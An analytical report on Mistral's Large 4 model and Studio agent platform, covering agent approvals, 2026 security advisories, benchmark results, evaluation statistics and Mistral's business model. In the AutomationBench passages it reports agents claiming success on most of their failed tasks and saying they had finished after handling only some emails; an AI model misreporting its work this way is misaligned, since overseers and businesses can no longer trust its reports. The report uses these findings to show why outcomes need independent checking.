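The last condition is that the agent has no way around the approval. If a payment tool requires approval but the agent can also run commands on a server that holds the payment system's password, the approval protects very little. Holloran also warns that approval isn't the same as authorisation. If a junior employee clicks "approve" on a €2 million transfer, the payment system still has to check separately whether that employee may authorise such an amount.

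Approvals are most useful for actions that are rare, serious and easy to check, such as opening a case file or releasing cargo. They are a poor substitute for permissions when an agent makes hundreds of small decisions a day.

### Security flaws in 2026

All of these limits are software, and in 2026 Mistral published several security advisories about flaws in its own software. In March, Mistral (2026) disclosed that a part of Studio that handles files didn't filter requests properly, so a malicious user could reach material they shouldn't have had access to. Mistral rated the flaw's severity 7.0 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no login and can read data but not change it.

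Mistral fixed the flaw in Studio versions 2026.1.3 and 2026.2.0 and urged on-premises customers to update. A bank that runs Studio itself stays exposed until its own staff install the update. Agent approvals would not have stopped an attacker, who would go directly to the files rather than through an agent.

The supply-chain attack on Mistral's SDK packages happened in May. Mistral (2026) traced it to a compromise of TanStack, a third-party software package, and found that the attack affected a developer's device but not Mistral's global infrastructure. The attackers published a version of Mistral's Python package that collected passwords and other credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral removed that version after about three hours. The attackers also altered JavaScript packages, but a mistake in those packages kept the malicious code from running.

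Removing the package didn't help customers who had already installed it. Mistral told them to clean the affected systems and replace every secret those systems could access. A company that gave each agent a few narrow credentials would have had much less to replace than one that kept all its passwords on the same server.

A Mistral advisory covers weaknesses in how Vibe, the company's assistant, handles permissions for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *CVE-2026-67623 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Vibe versions before 2.23.3. An attacker could prepare a software project so that using Vibe inside it ran the attacker's commands.

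INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the same flaw, is dated 5 August and rates it 8.6 out of 10. The commands ran with the user's full privileges. They started when Vibe checked the state of the project, so the model didn't have to request anything. A developer who carefully read every approval request could still have lost control of the computer by opening a stranger's project and starting Vibe.

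## How well the model and the systems built on it work

A bank could get poor payment reviews even if it runs its own copy of Large 4, encrypts its records and restricts its agents carefully. The quality of the reviews depends partly on the model, which outside organisations have tested, and partly on the bank's instructions, tools and data, which only the bank can test. Even accurate reviews may not save money if analysts spend as long checking them as they used to spend writing their own.

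### Large 4 on the Intelligence Index

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. On version 5 of the index, Large 4 scores 26 with high reasoning effort and 23 with medium. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58. Maier noted that Large 4 came tenth of 23 models in one of Artificial Analysis's comparisons.

Office work makes up only a quarter of the index, so a score of 26 doesn't mean that Large 4 completes 26% of office tasks.

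| Tests | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce spreadsheets, slides and memos for simulated business projects that last several weeks |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out tasks across several business applications |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents and meet every criterion |
| FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench | 25% | Change real software projects and do technical work through typed commands |
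| Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt | 25% | Carry out scientific research tasks and solve physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | 25% | Answer factual and academic questions, with a penalty for invented facts |

A shipping company choosing a model for customs documents would care mostly about the first three rows, but the physics problems in CritPt count for twice as much as AutomationBench. The tests are also mainly in English, so the results reflect little of Large 4's training on more than 160 languages, which could matter a great deal to a bank with Spanish or Polish customers.

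The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on an earlier version of the index and 25 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October. In version 5, 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, reported that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The best closed model's lead over the best downloadable one grew from 12 points to 26.

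The developers of open models may have trained them on the old public questions or similar ones. The new tests may also contain longer, harder tasks on which the models' scores would have differed anyway. We can't tell from the scores alone, but private tests are the better guide for a company whose documents weren't in any model's training data.

Based on these figures, the best open model scores at least 32, which is at least six points above Large 4. The leading open models are Chinese, and Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, placed the preview behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

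Mistral made a narrower claim on 6 October, when it described the preview as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". Three weeks later, on version 5, the preview tied with Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta. The released version is one point ahead. Large 4 leads Meta's model by much more in coding, at 41% to 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so Mistral's claim is much stronger for coding than for general use.

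### Cost and time per task

When the preview came out, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running it the model's biggest flaw. The released version costs considerably less to run. The table shows Artificial Analysis's averages per task on the index.

| Model | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 preview | 25 | $4.21 | 39.6 minutes |
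| Large 4, high reasoning | 26 | $2.06 | 20.0 minutes |
| Large 4, medium reasoning | 23 | $1.41 | 14.8 minutes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 | 4.6 minutes |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | $0.04 | 1.7 minutes |

Medium reasoning costs about a third less and scores three points lower, so it is a sensible setting to try first. But a company can't base its budget on these averages, because they combine single factual questions with projects in which the model may take up to 500 steps, and the company's own process could resemble either.

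### Coding and cybersecurity

Large 4 does best at programming. It scores 48% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which is based on complete software engineering tasks. Mistral calls this "effectively tied" with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and says Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task on average. Using fewer tokens probably helps a customer more than scoring a point or two higher, though the money saved also depends on each model's price per token.

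The preview scored 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index, slightly higher than the released model, even though Mistral said three more weeks of training had brought "massive improvements" in coding. The preview's score is the average of three results: 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mistral reports that the released model reaches 41% on Terminal-Bench. If the other two results had stayed the same, the average would have risen to 54%.

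The most likely explanation is a change in the testing setup. Artificial Analysis produced Mistral's October figures in private runs before it launched the current setup, so comparing the two totals is unsafe. Mistral also labels the preview's Terminal-Bench result as self-reported, so part of the 13-point gain on that test may come from the setup too.

Mistral published these scores for the released Large 4 and three Chinese open models:

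| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% | 41% |

FrontierCode tests whether a model can change a real open-source project well enough that its maintainers would accept the change. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead over DeepSeek on FrontierCode is 0.4 percentage points, or about half a task out of 132. On Terminal-Bench, it leads GLM-5.3 by less than one task out of 66. Large 4 is clearly among the best open models for coding, but these leads are too small to show that it is the best.

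FrontierCode's tasks are private, so Large 4 can't have raised its score by memorising them. It scored 19.7%, which means it falls short on most of the tasks, and a company should expect its programmers to review and often rewrite the model's code.

Mistral also commissioned comparisons in which people judged code without knowing which model wrote it. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, and to Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22%. This agrees with the other evidence that Large 4 is competitive with open models but well behind the best closed ones.

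The Cyber Index measures how well models find, reproduce and repair security flaws. Large 4 scores 51% in Mistral's chart, behind two other open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. Mistral nevertheless claims in the opening summary of its release post that Large 4 leads open models in defensive security.

In one test in that index, a model must reproduce a real flaw and then patch it. The preview scored 82%, higher than any other model. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than they are. It still matters to a security team that needs a model to do this work during an attack.

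### Work across several applications

AutomationBench is the benchmark closest to the office processes for which most companies would use Studio. Zapier, whose software connects business applications, built it from the kinds of processes its customers try to automate. In a typical task described in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a Zoom meeting is at the same time as a calendar event, and the agent has to look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled and post a summary in Slack.

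The agent has to work out on its own how to operate each application. Zapier also adds irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that override one another. Ordinary code then checks whether the right data ended up in the right place and whether the agent did any damage, so an agent can't succeed by emailing the whole company to reach the right person.

Zapier gives no credit for a partly finished task. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 7.6%.

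In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced a different way of scoring the 657 private tasks. A model's score on each task is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any business rule. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%, and the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%. Because of the partial credit, these results can't be used to measure progress since April.

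Progress since July has been rapid. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. Neon completes about 94% of the objectives, so most of its lost points come from broken rules. If it broke rules equally often on easy and hard tasks, it would have to break at least one rule in about one out of six tasks to score 79.3%. That would probably be too often for a company that plans to let an agent update customer records without supervision.

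Mistral cited AutomationBench in October as evidence that Large 4 works well as a general agent. The test is also part of the Intelligence Index, so Artificial Analysis has run it on Large 4 independently. A company planning this kind of agent should compare models' AutomationBench results before their overall scores.

Mistral also called Large 4 state-of-the-art among open models in finance and law, and listed Harvey's Legal Agent benchmark among its tests. In Artificial Analysis' version of that benchmark, models do 120 legal tasks from 24 practice areas, and a document with a significant invented fact gets no credit. That strictness is appropriate, because a lawyer can't use a contract review that cites a clause the contract doesn't contain.

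Finance deserves particular caution because it is the hardest of the six departments for agents, and it is where the manufacturer with the disputed haulage invoice would be starting. Across the models that Artificial Analysis tested in July, agents completed about a third of the objectives in finance tasks, compared with around 60% in customer support and operations.

### Which jobs need the larger model

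The introductory example in Mistral's guide to managed agents uses Mistral Medium, but Mistral (2026) has since deprecated Medium 3.5 and directs new projects to Large 4. On the index, Medium 3.5 costs about a quarter less per task than Large 4 with medium reasoning, but it scores 5 and Large 4 scores 23.

Mistral Small 4 is a more interesting alternative because it scores only one point lower than Medium 3.5 and costs $0.04 per task. A company could run about 50 average tasks on Small 4 for the price of one on Large 4 with high reasoning.

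Some evidence suggests that a small model is enough for simple steps. Shepard and Salimans also wrote a set of easy tasks with explicit instructions and no misleading records. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, completed 97% of these but only 1.5% of the regular ones. Mistral's small model may not do exactly as well, but the same pattern probably holds.

In the invoice example, a small model could extract the supplier, order number and amount, because the developer can say exactly what to look for and code can check the result. Investigating the €1,400 difference is a better use of Large 4, because the agent has to search the contract, pick out the rule about waiting time and find the gate records. A workflow can use a different model for each step, so the manufacturer can pay for Large 4 only when the amounts don't match.

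### How much the rest of the system matters

Haiku's low score on the regular tasks had less to do with the model than it seems. Even small models such as Haiku scored around 80 to 100% when given hints that Shepard and Salimans wrote for each task. The hints named the right interfaces and gave clues about what to enter, but not the values themselves.

Limiting the tools helped much less. When the researchers gave models only the tools a task required, in a simpler format, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 14.3% and Haiku's rose from 1.5% to 3.8%.

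A company can write such hints only for recurring work that it understands, but most of the work companies want to automate is of this kind. The manufacturer could write a skill telling the agent that waiting times are in the gate records, where to find those records and which column to read. Spending an afternoon on this could improve the results more than switching to a better model.

The researchers also described the models' usual failures. The models gave up after a generic search found nothing, or assumed that data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Given a list of 12 emails, they often handled only some and reported that they had finished. A workflow can prevent this last mistake because its code can start a separate activity for each email and count the results.

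Models also tend to succeed on different tasks. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 71% of the tasks that Opus 4.7 solved, and Opus failed 70% of those that Gemini solved, although their total scores were almost equal. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on a public ranking to find the best model for its invoices and has to test several on its own cases.

### Finding the cause of a mistake

If the agent wrongly recommends paying the haulage firm's full €12,400, the accountant can see the error but not its cause. A developer can find the cause in the trace, which records the model calls, tool calls and approvals in a run.

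Three different failures can lead the agent to the same recommendation. If it never opened the gate records, the developer can add that step to the instructions. If it opened them but got seven hours instead of four, clearer instructions won't help, and the developer might have ordinary code do the subtraction. If the tool returned last month's records, the fault is in the connector, not the model.

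A trace is less reliable as evidence of why the model made a choice, because any written reasoning it includes may leave out something that influenced the model. The tool calls are more reliable evidence because the software recorded them as they happened.

### Testing a change before release

To tell whether a new set of instructions is better overall, a company needs an offline evaluation rather than a reading of individual traces. The evaluation runs the system on saved cases with known answers. The manufacturer could collect 200 old disputes, record what its accountants decided and compare the agent's recommendations with those decisions.

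The evaluation should check what the system did, not what the agent reported. In the AutomationBench study, Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. If the manufacturer counted every message like "payment recorded" as a success, it would miss most of the agent's failures. It should check that the payment appears in a test copy of the accounts system and that nothing else changed.

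Small differences between versions can be due to luck. Suppose the old instructions give the right answer in 88% of 200 cases, and the new ones in 92% of a different 200. The usual measure of luck is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a result. For the difference between two separate sets of cases, it is:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 200) ≈ 0.030

The gap of 4 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 18% of the time. The result is mildly encouraging, but too weak to justify a release by itself. With the same percentages, the manufacturer would need around 450 cases per version for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common minimum.

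It can learn more from its cases by running both versions on the same 200. The old version gets 176 right and the new one 184, and neither got easier disputes than the other. Only the cases where the versions disagree affect the comparison.

| | Wrong before, right now | Right before, wrong now | Chance of a split this uneven if the versions are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 10 | 2 | About 4% |
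| Many disagreements | 20 | 12 | About 22% |

The new version gets eight more cases right in each row. In the top row, this is fairly good evidence of an improvement. In the bottom row, the new instructions corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, so the gain could easily be luck.

Someone should also read the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, even if there are only a few. If ten corrections each save the company €50, but one of the two new mistakes is paying a fraudulent invoice for €30,000, the old version is better despite its lower score.

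Models can give different answers to the same case, so it's worth running each version several times. If the team keeps adjusting the instructions until all 200 cases pass, the score will stop predicting how the system handles new invoices. The manufacturer can guard against this by hiding some cases from the people who write the instructions, the same approach Artificial Analysis took with version 5 of its index.

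### Model judges on live traffic

Tests on old cases don't cover new suppliers or changed contracts. Companies can also evaluate live traffic, but the right answers aren't yet known. Studio's evaluation tools let them use a model as a judge to score a run against written criteria, such as whether the recommendation cites a clause in the contract.

A judge also makes mistakes, and when most runs are correct, its false alarms can outnumber the real errors. Suppose a bank's agent completes 1,000 reviews a day and gets 50 wrong. The judge catches 80% of the wrong reviews and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong reviews and 95 correct ones, and misses the other 10 wrong reviews.

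The real error rate is 5%, but a manager who looked only at the judge's total would think it was 13.5%. The flags are still useful, because the 135 flagged reviews contain 40 mistakes, whereas a random sample of 135 would contain about seven. To learn the real error rate, the bank also needs analysts to check a random sample of the reviews the judge passed.

A judge that runs on the same model as the agent may also repeat the agent's mistakes. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies in its tests of office work, to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. A bank could similarly choose a judge from a different developer than its agent's model.

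### Which instructions were running

When a company finds a mistake, it needs to know which instructions produced it. In *Version control for prompts & skills in Studio*, Mistral promises that nobody can alter a saved version. Each prompt or skill has a named owner and a log of who changed it and when. A team can compare two versions and return to the older one within minutes.

Mistral acknowledges that many companies already keep prompts in version-controlled code. The advantage it claims is that employees who aren't programmers can now change them too. An accounts manager who knows the rule about waiting time can edit the instruction and try it immediately. Moving the new version into production can still trigger the company's usual tests.

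This helps if those tests exist. Without them, it mainly makes untested instructions easier to release to customers. A sentence that fixes how the agent handles one supplier's invoices may confuse it about another's, and the accounts manager is unlikely to notice by trying two or three examples.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its tools and the documents it reads, and going back to an old prompt doesn't restore these. A company that saved its prompts during Large 4's preview could return to them in November, but on Mistral's API they would run on a differently trained model. To reproduce a past decision, the company would also need to record the model version and the retrieved documents, and even then the model may answer differently.

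Mistral argues that a separate prompt catalogue can't show whether a prompt works, while Studio can trace an output back to the prompt version that produced it. That tracing depends on Observability, and Mistral limits traces and evaluations to Enterprise-tier customers. Other customers get the version history but not the main tools for checking whether a new version is better.

Teams can still do much of the testing themselves. A small accounts department could keep 200 old invoices and write a short program that runs each one through the workflow and lists the answers that differ from last time. Live monitoring is harder to replace, because someone has to collect and store every run.

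### Hours saved inside Mistral

Mistral's clearest claims about business results concern its own staff. Mistral says that the agent that investigates failures in its live systems saves hundreds of hours a month, and that a system that handles product feedback saves 35 hours a week.

The feedback system does about one full-time job, since the standard working week in France is 35 hours. That week comes to about 150 hours a month, so 300 hours saved on incidents would equal two engineers' work for a month. These savings are worthwhile for a technology company, but not enormous.

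Any count of hours saved is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe how long people would have taken without the system. The time they spend checking its work must also be subtracted. Suppose the incident agent handles 600 alerts a month and saves an engineer 30 minutes on each, or 300 hours in total. If the engineer needs ten minutes to verify each finding, the real saving is 200 hours. If one finding in ten also misleads the engineer and wastes an hour, the saving falls to 140 hours.

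Mistral is an unusually favourable place for such a system because its engineers built the platform, know its weaknesses and can change it the same day. Its figures show what skilled users can achieve, but a bank's first agent will probably do worse. For incidents, the time until service is restored would also be a better measure than hours saved, because an outage harms customers far more than it harms the engineers who repair it.

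### Results from customers

Of the seven customers and partners that Mistral quoted in November, only CMA CGM described a measurable result. Julien Smadja, its vice president for AI, said each new process takes "weeks rather than months."

This account comes from a customer, which makes it more valuable than Mistral's own claims, though it appeared in Mistral's announcement. It covers how quickly CMA CGM builds a system, but not whether cargo leaves the port sooner, how often the system makes mistakes or how much the company saves. Smadja also didn't say which earlier projects took months. If they were the company's first, part of the improvement would come from practice and from reusing the connections to company systems built for those projects.

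Smadja said CMA CGM also had help from Mistral's engineers in building its systems, and that its own teams and partners will do more of the building in future. Until CMA CGM's staff have built systems in "weeks" on their own, a company without those engineers can't count on the same speed.

ABANCA and BNP Paribas spoke about control over their systems and gave no results. Accenture, Alten, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services gave no figures. All four sell services that help companies adopt AI, so they benefit when customers choose a platform the firms know.

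The US consultancy Booz Allen ran its own test and reported that Large 4 found security flaws in source code at a rate that matched other leading models, at an attractive cost. This supports Mistral's cybersecurity claims for the model, but it isn't evidence about Studio, which Booz Allen did not test.

A company that wants better evidence can produce it within a few weeks. The manufacturer could send half of its disputed invoices, chosen at random, through the new system and leave the rest to its accountants. It would then compare the two groups on the minutes spent per invoice, the errors that a later audit finds and the amounts paid.

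Suppose an accountant normally takes 20 minutes to handle a dispute. With the agent, she spends six minutes checking its recommendation, and in one case out of ten she has to start again, which takes another 20 minutes. Her average falls to eight minutes. At €40 an hour, the company saves €8 per dispute, or about €6 after paying roughly €2 for the model.

One unnoticed overpayment of €1,400 would cancel the savings from more than 230 disputes, so reducing mistakes is much more valuable to this company than finding a cheaper model.

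### Why pilots stall

Alten's chief AI officer, Gualtiero Bazzana, said in Mistral's announcement that "most industrial AI projects still stall at the pilot stage". He gave no figures, and his company sells help with this problem. Capgemini's strategy chief, Fernando Alvarez, blamed a lack of tools to observe and evaluate a system. Studio provides such tools.

AutomationBench suggests another reason, because Haiku did very well on the simple tasks and very badly on the regular ones. A pilot often resembles the simple tasks, because the team picks a few clean examples and tells the agent exactly what to do. In production, the agent has to deal with duplicate suppliers, outdated spreadsheets and undocumented exceptions, so it can seem to fail for no obvious reason when the model hasn't changed.

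Better monitoring would show the manufacturer where such a system goes wrong, but someone would still have to clean up the supplier list, write down the exceptions and decide which rule takes priority. A team can estimate early how much of this work is needed by choosing its pilot cases at random from last month's invoices, without excluding the ones that took accountants hours.

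## How Mistral earns money from a model anyone can download

A bank that downloads Large 4 and runs it for its own work owes Mistral nothing. Mistral still has to pay for training the model, so it depends on income from other products and services.

### What Mistral sells

The table combines the product list on Mistral's website with the plans in Mistral's *Pricing* and the token prices for Large 4.

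| Product | What the customer pays for | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Running models on Mistral's servers | $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4 |
| Vibe | An assistant for office work and coding | $14.99 a month for one person, $24.99 per user for a team |
| Studio | Usage, plus an Enterprise contract for some features | Part of the same plans as Vibe |
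| Forge | Training and customising models | None |
| Compute | Reserved GPUs in Europe | None |
| Engineers | Mistral staff who help build a customer's systems | None |
| Licences | Permission to sell access to Large 4, or for a large company to use certain other models | None |

Much of this range is new. According to Mistral's company timeline, Compute dates from June 2025, Studio from October 2025 and Forge from March 2026.

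Forge also replaces a simpler product, the fine-tuning service in Mistral AI's API. Developers could use that service without a sales meeting, but Mistral AI no longer actively supports it. Early Forge partners include Ericsson and the European Space Agency, so a lift manufacturer with 20,000 fault reports may be a small customer by comparison.

The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but Mistral's pricing page misleadingly suggests otherwise. In the page's questions and answers, Mistral writes that open-weight models such as Mistral 7B are under Apache 2.0 for research and individual use, and that commercial deployments need a Mistral licence. A company that relied on this answer could pay for permission it already has.

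### Revenue, investors and datacentres

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that the company's annualised revenue run rate was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). A run rate projects a full year's revenue from a recent period's.

VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) reported in May that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion (about $1.17 billion) in revenue for 2026. It also repeated an earlier statement by Mensch that the company was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. The 2026 revenue target is much harder to reach than the recurring revenue target.

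A run rate of $400 million is about $33 million a month. If Mistral started 2026 at that level, growth of about 9% a month would bring it to a run rate of $1 billion by December. To take in $1.17 billion over the whole year, it would need to grow by 18% a month and end the year at a run rate of about $2.5 billion. That may be possible, since growth averaged 28% a month over the previous year, but that growth started from a run rate of $20 million, and it's harder to grow that fast from a larger base.

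Mistral did not break down any of these figures by product. VentureBeat wrote that the company depends almost entirely on businesses and governments, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which also earn a lot from consumer subscriptions. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reports more than 125 large enterprise customers. If they supplied the whole €1 billion, each would pay up to €8 million a year on average. Mistral therefore needs large contracts, and losing a few would hurt its revenue.

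That post announced a €3 billion funding round in September 2026. Samsung Electronics led the round, which valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) noted that the valuation had nearly doubled. The new valuation was about 21 times the revenue Mistral hoped to earn in 2026.

Much of the spending goes into datacentres. In May, Mistral described a €4 billion programme in France and Sweden that would reach 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. It had borrowed $830 million from seven banks in March to help pay for construction. The 2030 goal is 25 times the 40-megawatt capacity of its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris.

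Mistral can't pay for a gigawatt of datacentre capacity with €4 billion if it also has to buy the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that an AI datacentre of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Mistral will need far more capital or customers who pay early.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reported that ASML, Capgemini, CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the French state-owned investor Caisse des Dépôts had bought computing power from Mistral for several years ahead. These contracts should make it easier for Mistral to borrow, because lenders can see who will use the machines. The buyers take the risk that Mistral builds the capacity late.

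Several of Mistral's customers have also invested in it. ASML is its largest shareholder, uses its models and has bought future computing power. BNP Paribas, its first customer, has invested in Mistral and lent to it. Luxembourg is a client and a shareholder. These customers know Mistral well, but they benefit when it succeeds, so their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of customers with no stake in it.

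### What Studio costs

One plan covers Vibe, Studio and the API, according to Mistral's *Subscription*, and Studio has no separate subscription. Even the free plan includes Studio. Each plan comes with some monthly usage, and customers can pay for more as they go.

For an agent, the extra usage consists of tokens and some tool calls. The August 2026 API edition of Mistral's *Pricing* lists web searches at $30 per 1,000, or three cents each. The payment review described earlier costs about five cents in tokens on Large 4. If the agent uses Mistral's search once to look for news about the recipient, the total rises to about eight cents. Five searches would cost 15 cents, about three times as much as the tokens.

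Other charges are harder to predict. *Beta Admin Billing* shows that Mistral counts workflow runs, skill activations, connector use and searches of its managed index. Mistral's price lists from August and October don't include a charge for workflow runs. Runs may be free while Workflows is in preview, or Mistral may include them in the plan. A company that expects a million runs a month should get a price in writing before building anything.

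Companies can set a monthly spending limit, but when they reach it, Mistral may suspend their API access until the next month or until an administrator raises the limit, according to Mistral's *Usage and limits*. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore leave the whole company without API access for the rest of the month. Administrators can also limit each workspace separately, so an experiment can reach its limit without interrupting work on payments or cargo.

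The largest costs are probably in Enterprise contracts, whose prices customers negotiate.

| What a company wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| To try an agent or workflow | Any plan, including the free one |
| Traces and evaluations in Studio | Enterprise |
| Studio's control plane on its own machines | Enterprise |
| Audit logs | Enterprise |
| Employees signing in through the company's own login system | Enterprise |
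| A custom service guarantee and dedicated support | Enterprise |

Mistral gives the model away and charges for much of what a regulated company needs to use it with Studio. A developer can build a prototype without any of the Enterprise features, but a bank can't easily do without them in production, because it has to show its auditors who did what and keep some records on its own systems.

In August, Mistral also sold "Enterprise APIs" at 75% above list price, with regional data controls, a service guarantee, higher usage limits and better support. At that rate, the tokens for a payment review on Large 4 would cost 8.7 cents instead of five. The October price list still advertised this service but no longer stated the surcharge.

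### The argument for giving the weights away

Executives at Mistral have explained parts of their strategy in public, and the rest follows from what the company does.

| Premise | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Open weights win trust and lead more companies to adopt the model. | Stated |
| Companies need more than weights to run agents. | Stated |
| Mistral is best placed to supply the rest. | Stated |
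| The licence keeps rival hosts from selling the model freely. | Inferred from the licence |
| The proceeds can pay for the next model. | Inferred |

In March 2025, Mensch was already presenting openness as a way to beat richer competitors, according to *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025). He told Time (2026), "What matters is for customers to take AI systems and make them their own."

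He made the second claim at Mistral's conference in May 2026. To bring AI into a large company, he said, "you actually need, as an AI provider, to own the full stack", meaning everything from the datacentre to the application. Mistral made the third claim in its September announcement, where it called itself the only company in the world building that full stack around open weights.

Products that people use together are complements, and when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. For example, free maps make people more willing to buy a phone. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in a 2002 essay that this explains why large companies pay for the development of free software. If Mistral makes a good model free, companies have more money and more reason to buy the servers, software and help they need to use it.

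The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, and some of them make others less likely. A stricter licence, for instance, protects Mistral's inference sales but gives companies a reason to adopt another model.

### Whether openness brings customers

BNP Paribas seems to be a good example of the first premise. The bank deployed Mistral's models on its own machines because of its security requirements. Its corporate and institutional division now has 65,000 users on its language model platform. In a video that Mistral showed at its May conference, the bank said AI agents that check customers' identities had cut the share of incomplete files from 80% to 10% and the processing time from weeks to days.

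A company can run a model on its own machines even if the developer hasn't published the weights. Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025 without open weights and still let enterprise customers host it themselves. BNP Paribas could have got a private copy of Large 4 in the same way.

Publishing the weights also gives cautious customers good reasons to choose Mistral over a company with a closed model. They can test the actual model before talking to a salesperson, and keep using their copy if Mistral goes bankrupt or raises its prices. Other developers do work that Mistral would otherwise have to pay for, such as the vLLM project's instructions for running Large 4 and Unsloth's compressed versions.

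They aren't reasons to choose Mistral over Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models also have open weights and often score higher. A company that cares only about owning a capable model may well pick a Chinese one. Mistral argues in its release post that Large 4 has a "clear lineage" because Mistral trained it from scratch on European infrastructure. A defence ministry might insist on that, but the origin matters less to a furniture maker that runs the model on its own servers.

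So Mistral probably wins customers' trust as much by being European as by being open. Being European is a weaker selling point in Singapore or Morocco, where Mistral also works with governments. There, the appeal may be that the company is neither American nor Chinese.

### Customers who could run everything themselves

The second premise fails for any customer with the staff to build its own platform. That customer can download Large 4 and add open-source agent software without contacting Mistral. Such companies are likely to be large, so Mistral would miss out on the customers with the most money.

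Mistral reported in August that most of its customers already run its models in their own datacentres and cloud environments. It earns nothing from the tokens these customers generate, so it has to charge them for something else. BNP Paribas shows that this can work. The bank had the skills to deploy the models itself but evidently found Mistral's software worthwhile, and it runs Studio on its own infrastructure, which requires an Enterprise contract.

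Cost also keeps many companies on Mistral's API. Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* (2026) calculated that running Large 3 or Small 4 on rented GPUs usually costs more per token than using Mistral's API. The break-even point was between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day, more than one cluster of GPUs could process. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it would have gained from the opposite result. Its analysis doesn't cover Large 4, but the earlier calculation for that model also suggested that the API would cost most companies less.

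Free self-hosting can make or lose money for Mistral, depending on how many of the companies would otherwise have paid for the API and how many later sign Enterprise contracts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies download the model. Ninety would never have bought anything, so they cost Mistral almost nothing. Five would have spent $100,000 each on the API, a loss of $500,000. The other five sign Enterprise contracts for $300,000 each, which brings in $1.5 million and leaves Mistral $1 million ahead. If 20 companies would have used the API and only two sign contracts, Mistral loses $1.4 million at the same prices. Mistral would need the real figures to know whether open release makes money.

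Large 4's licence suggests that Mistral expects to earn more from its platform than from the model. The licence omits the revenue limit found in Medium 3.5's, so Mistral gave up licence fees from large banks and manufacturers, the customers it wants for Studio. It kept its protection against other companies hosting the model.

### Who else can supply the rest

Mistral's claim to be the only company with the full stack is too strong. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, runs its own cloud and sells tools for building agents. Google offers the open Gemma models alongside its own chips, cloud and agent platform, though it keeps its best models closed. Mistral is more unusual among European companies, and a customer that wants open models, a cloud and agent tools from one European supplier has few alternatives.

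Many customers don't want to buy everything from one supplier. VentureBeat pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer AI platforms closely tied to cloud services most large companies already use. A retailer whose sales data is in Amazon's cloud may find it easier to build agents there, even if Studio is a better product.

Mistral's best argument is that it knows its own models and can send its own engineers, as it did for CMA CGM. This help is valuable because good instructions and clean data can matter more than the choice of model, as the AutomationBench results showed.

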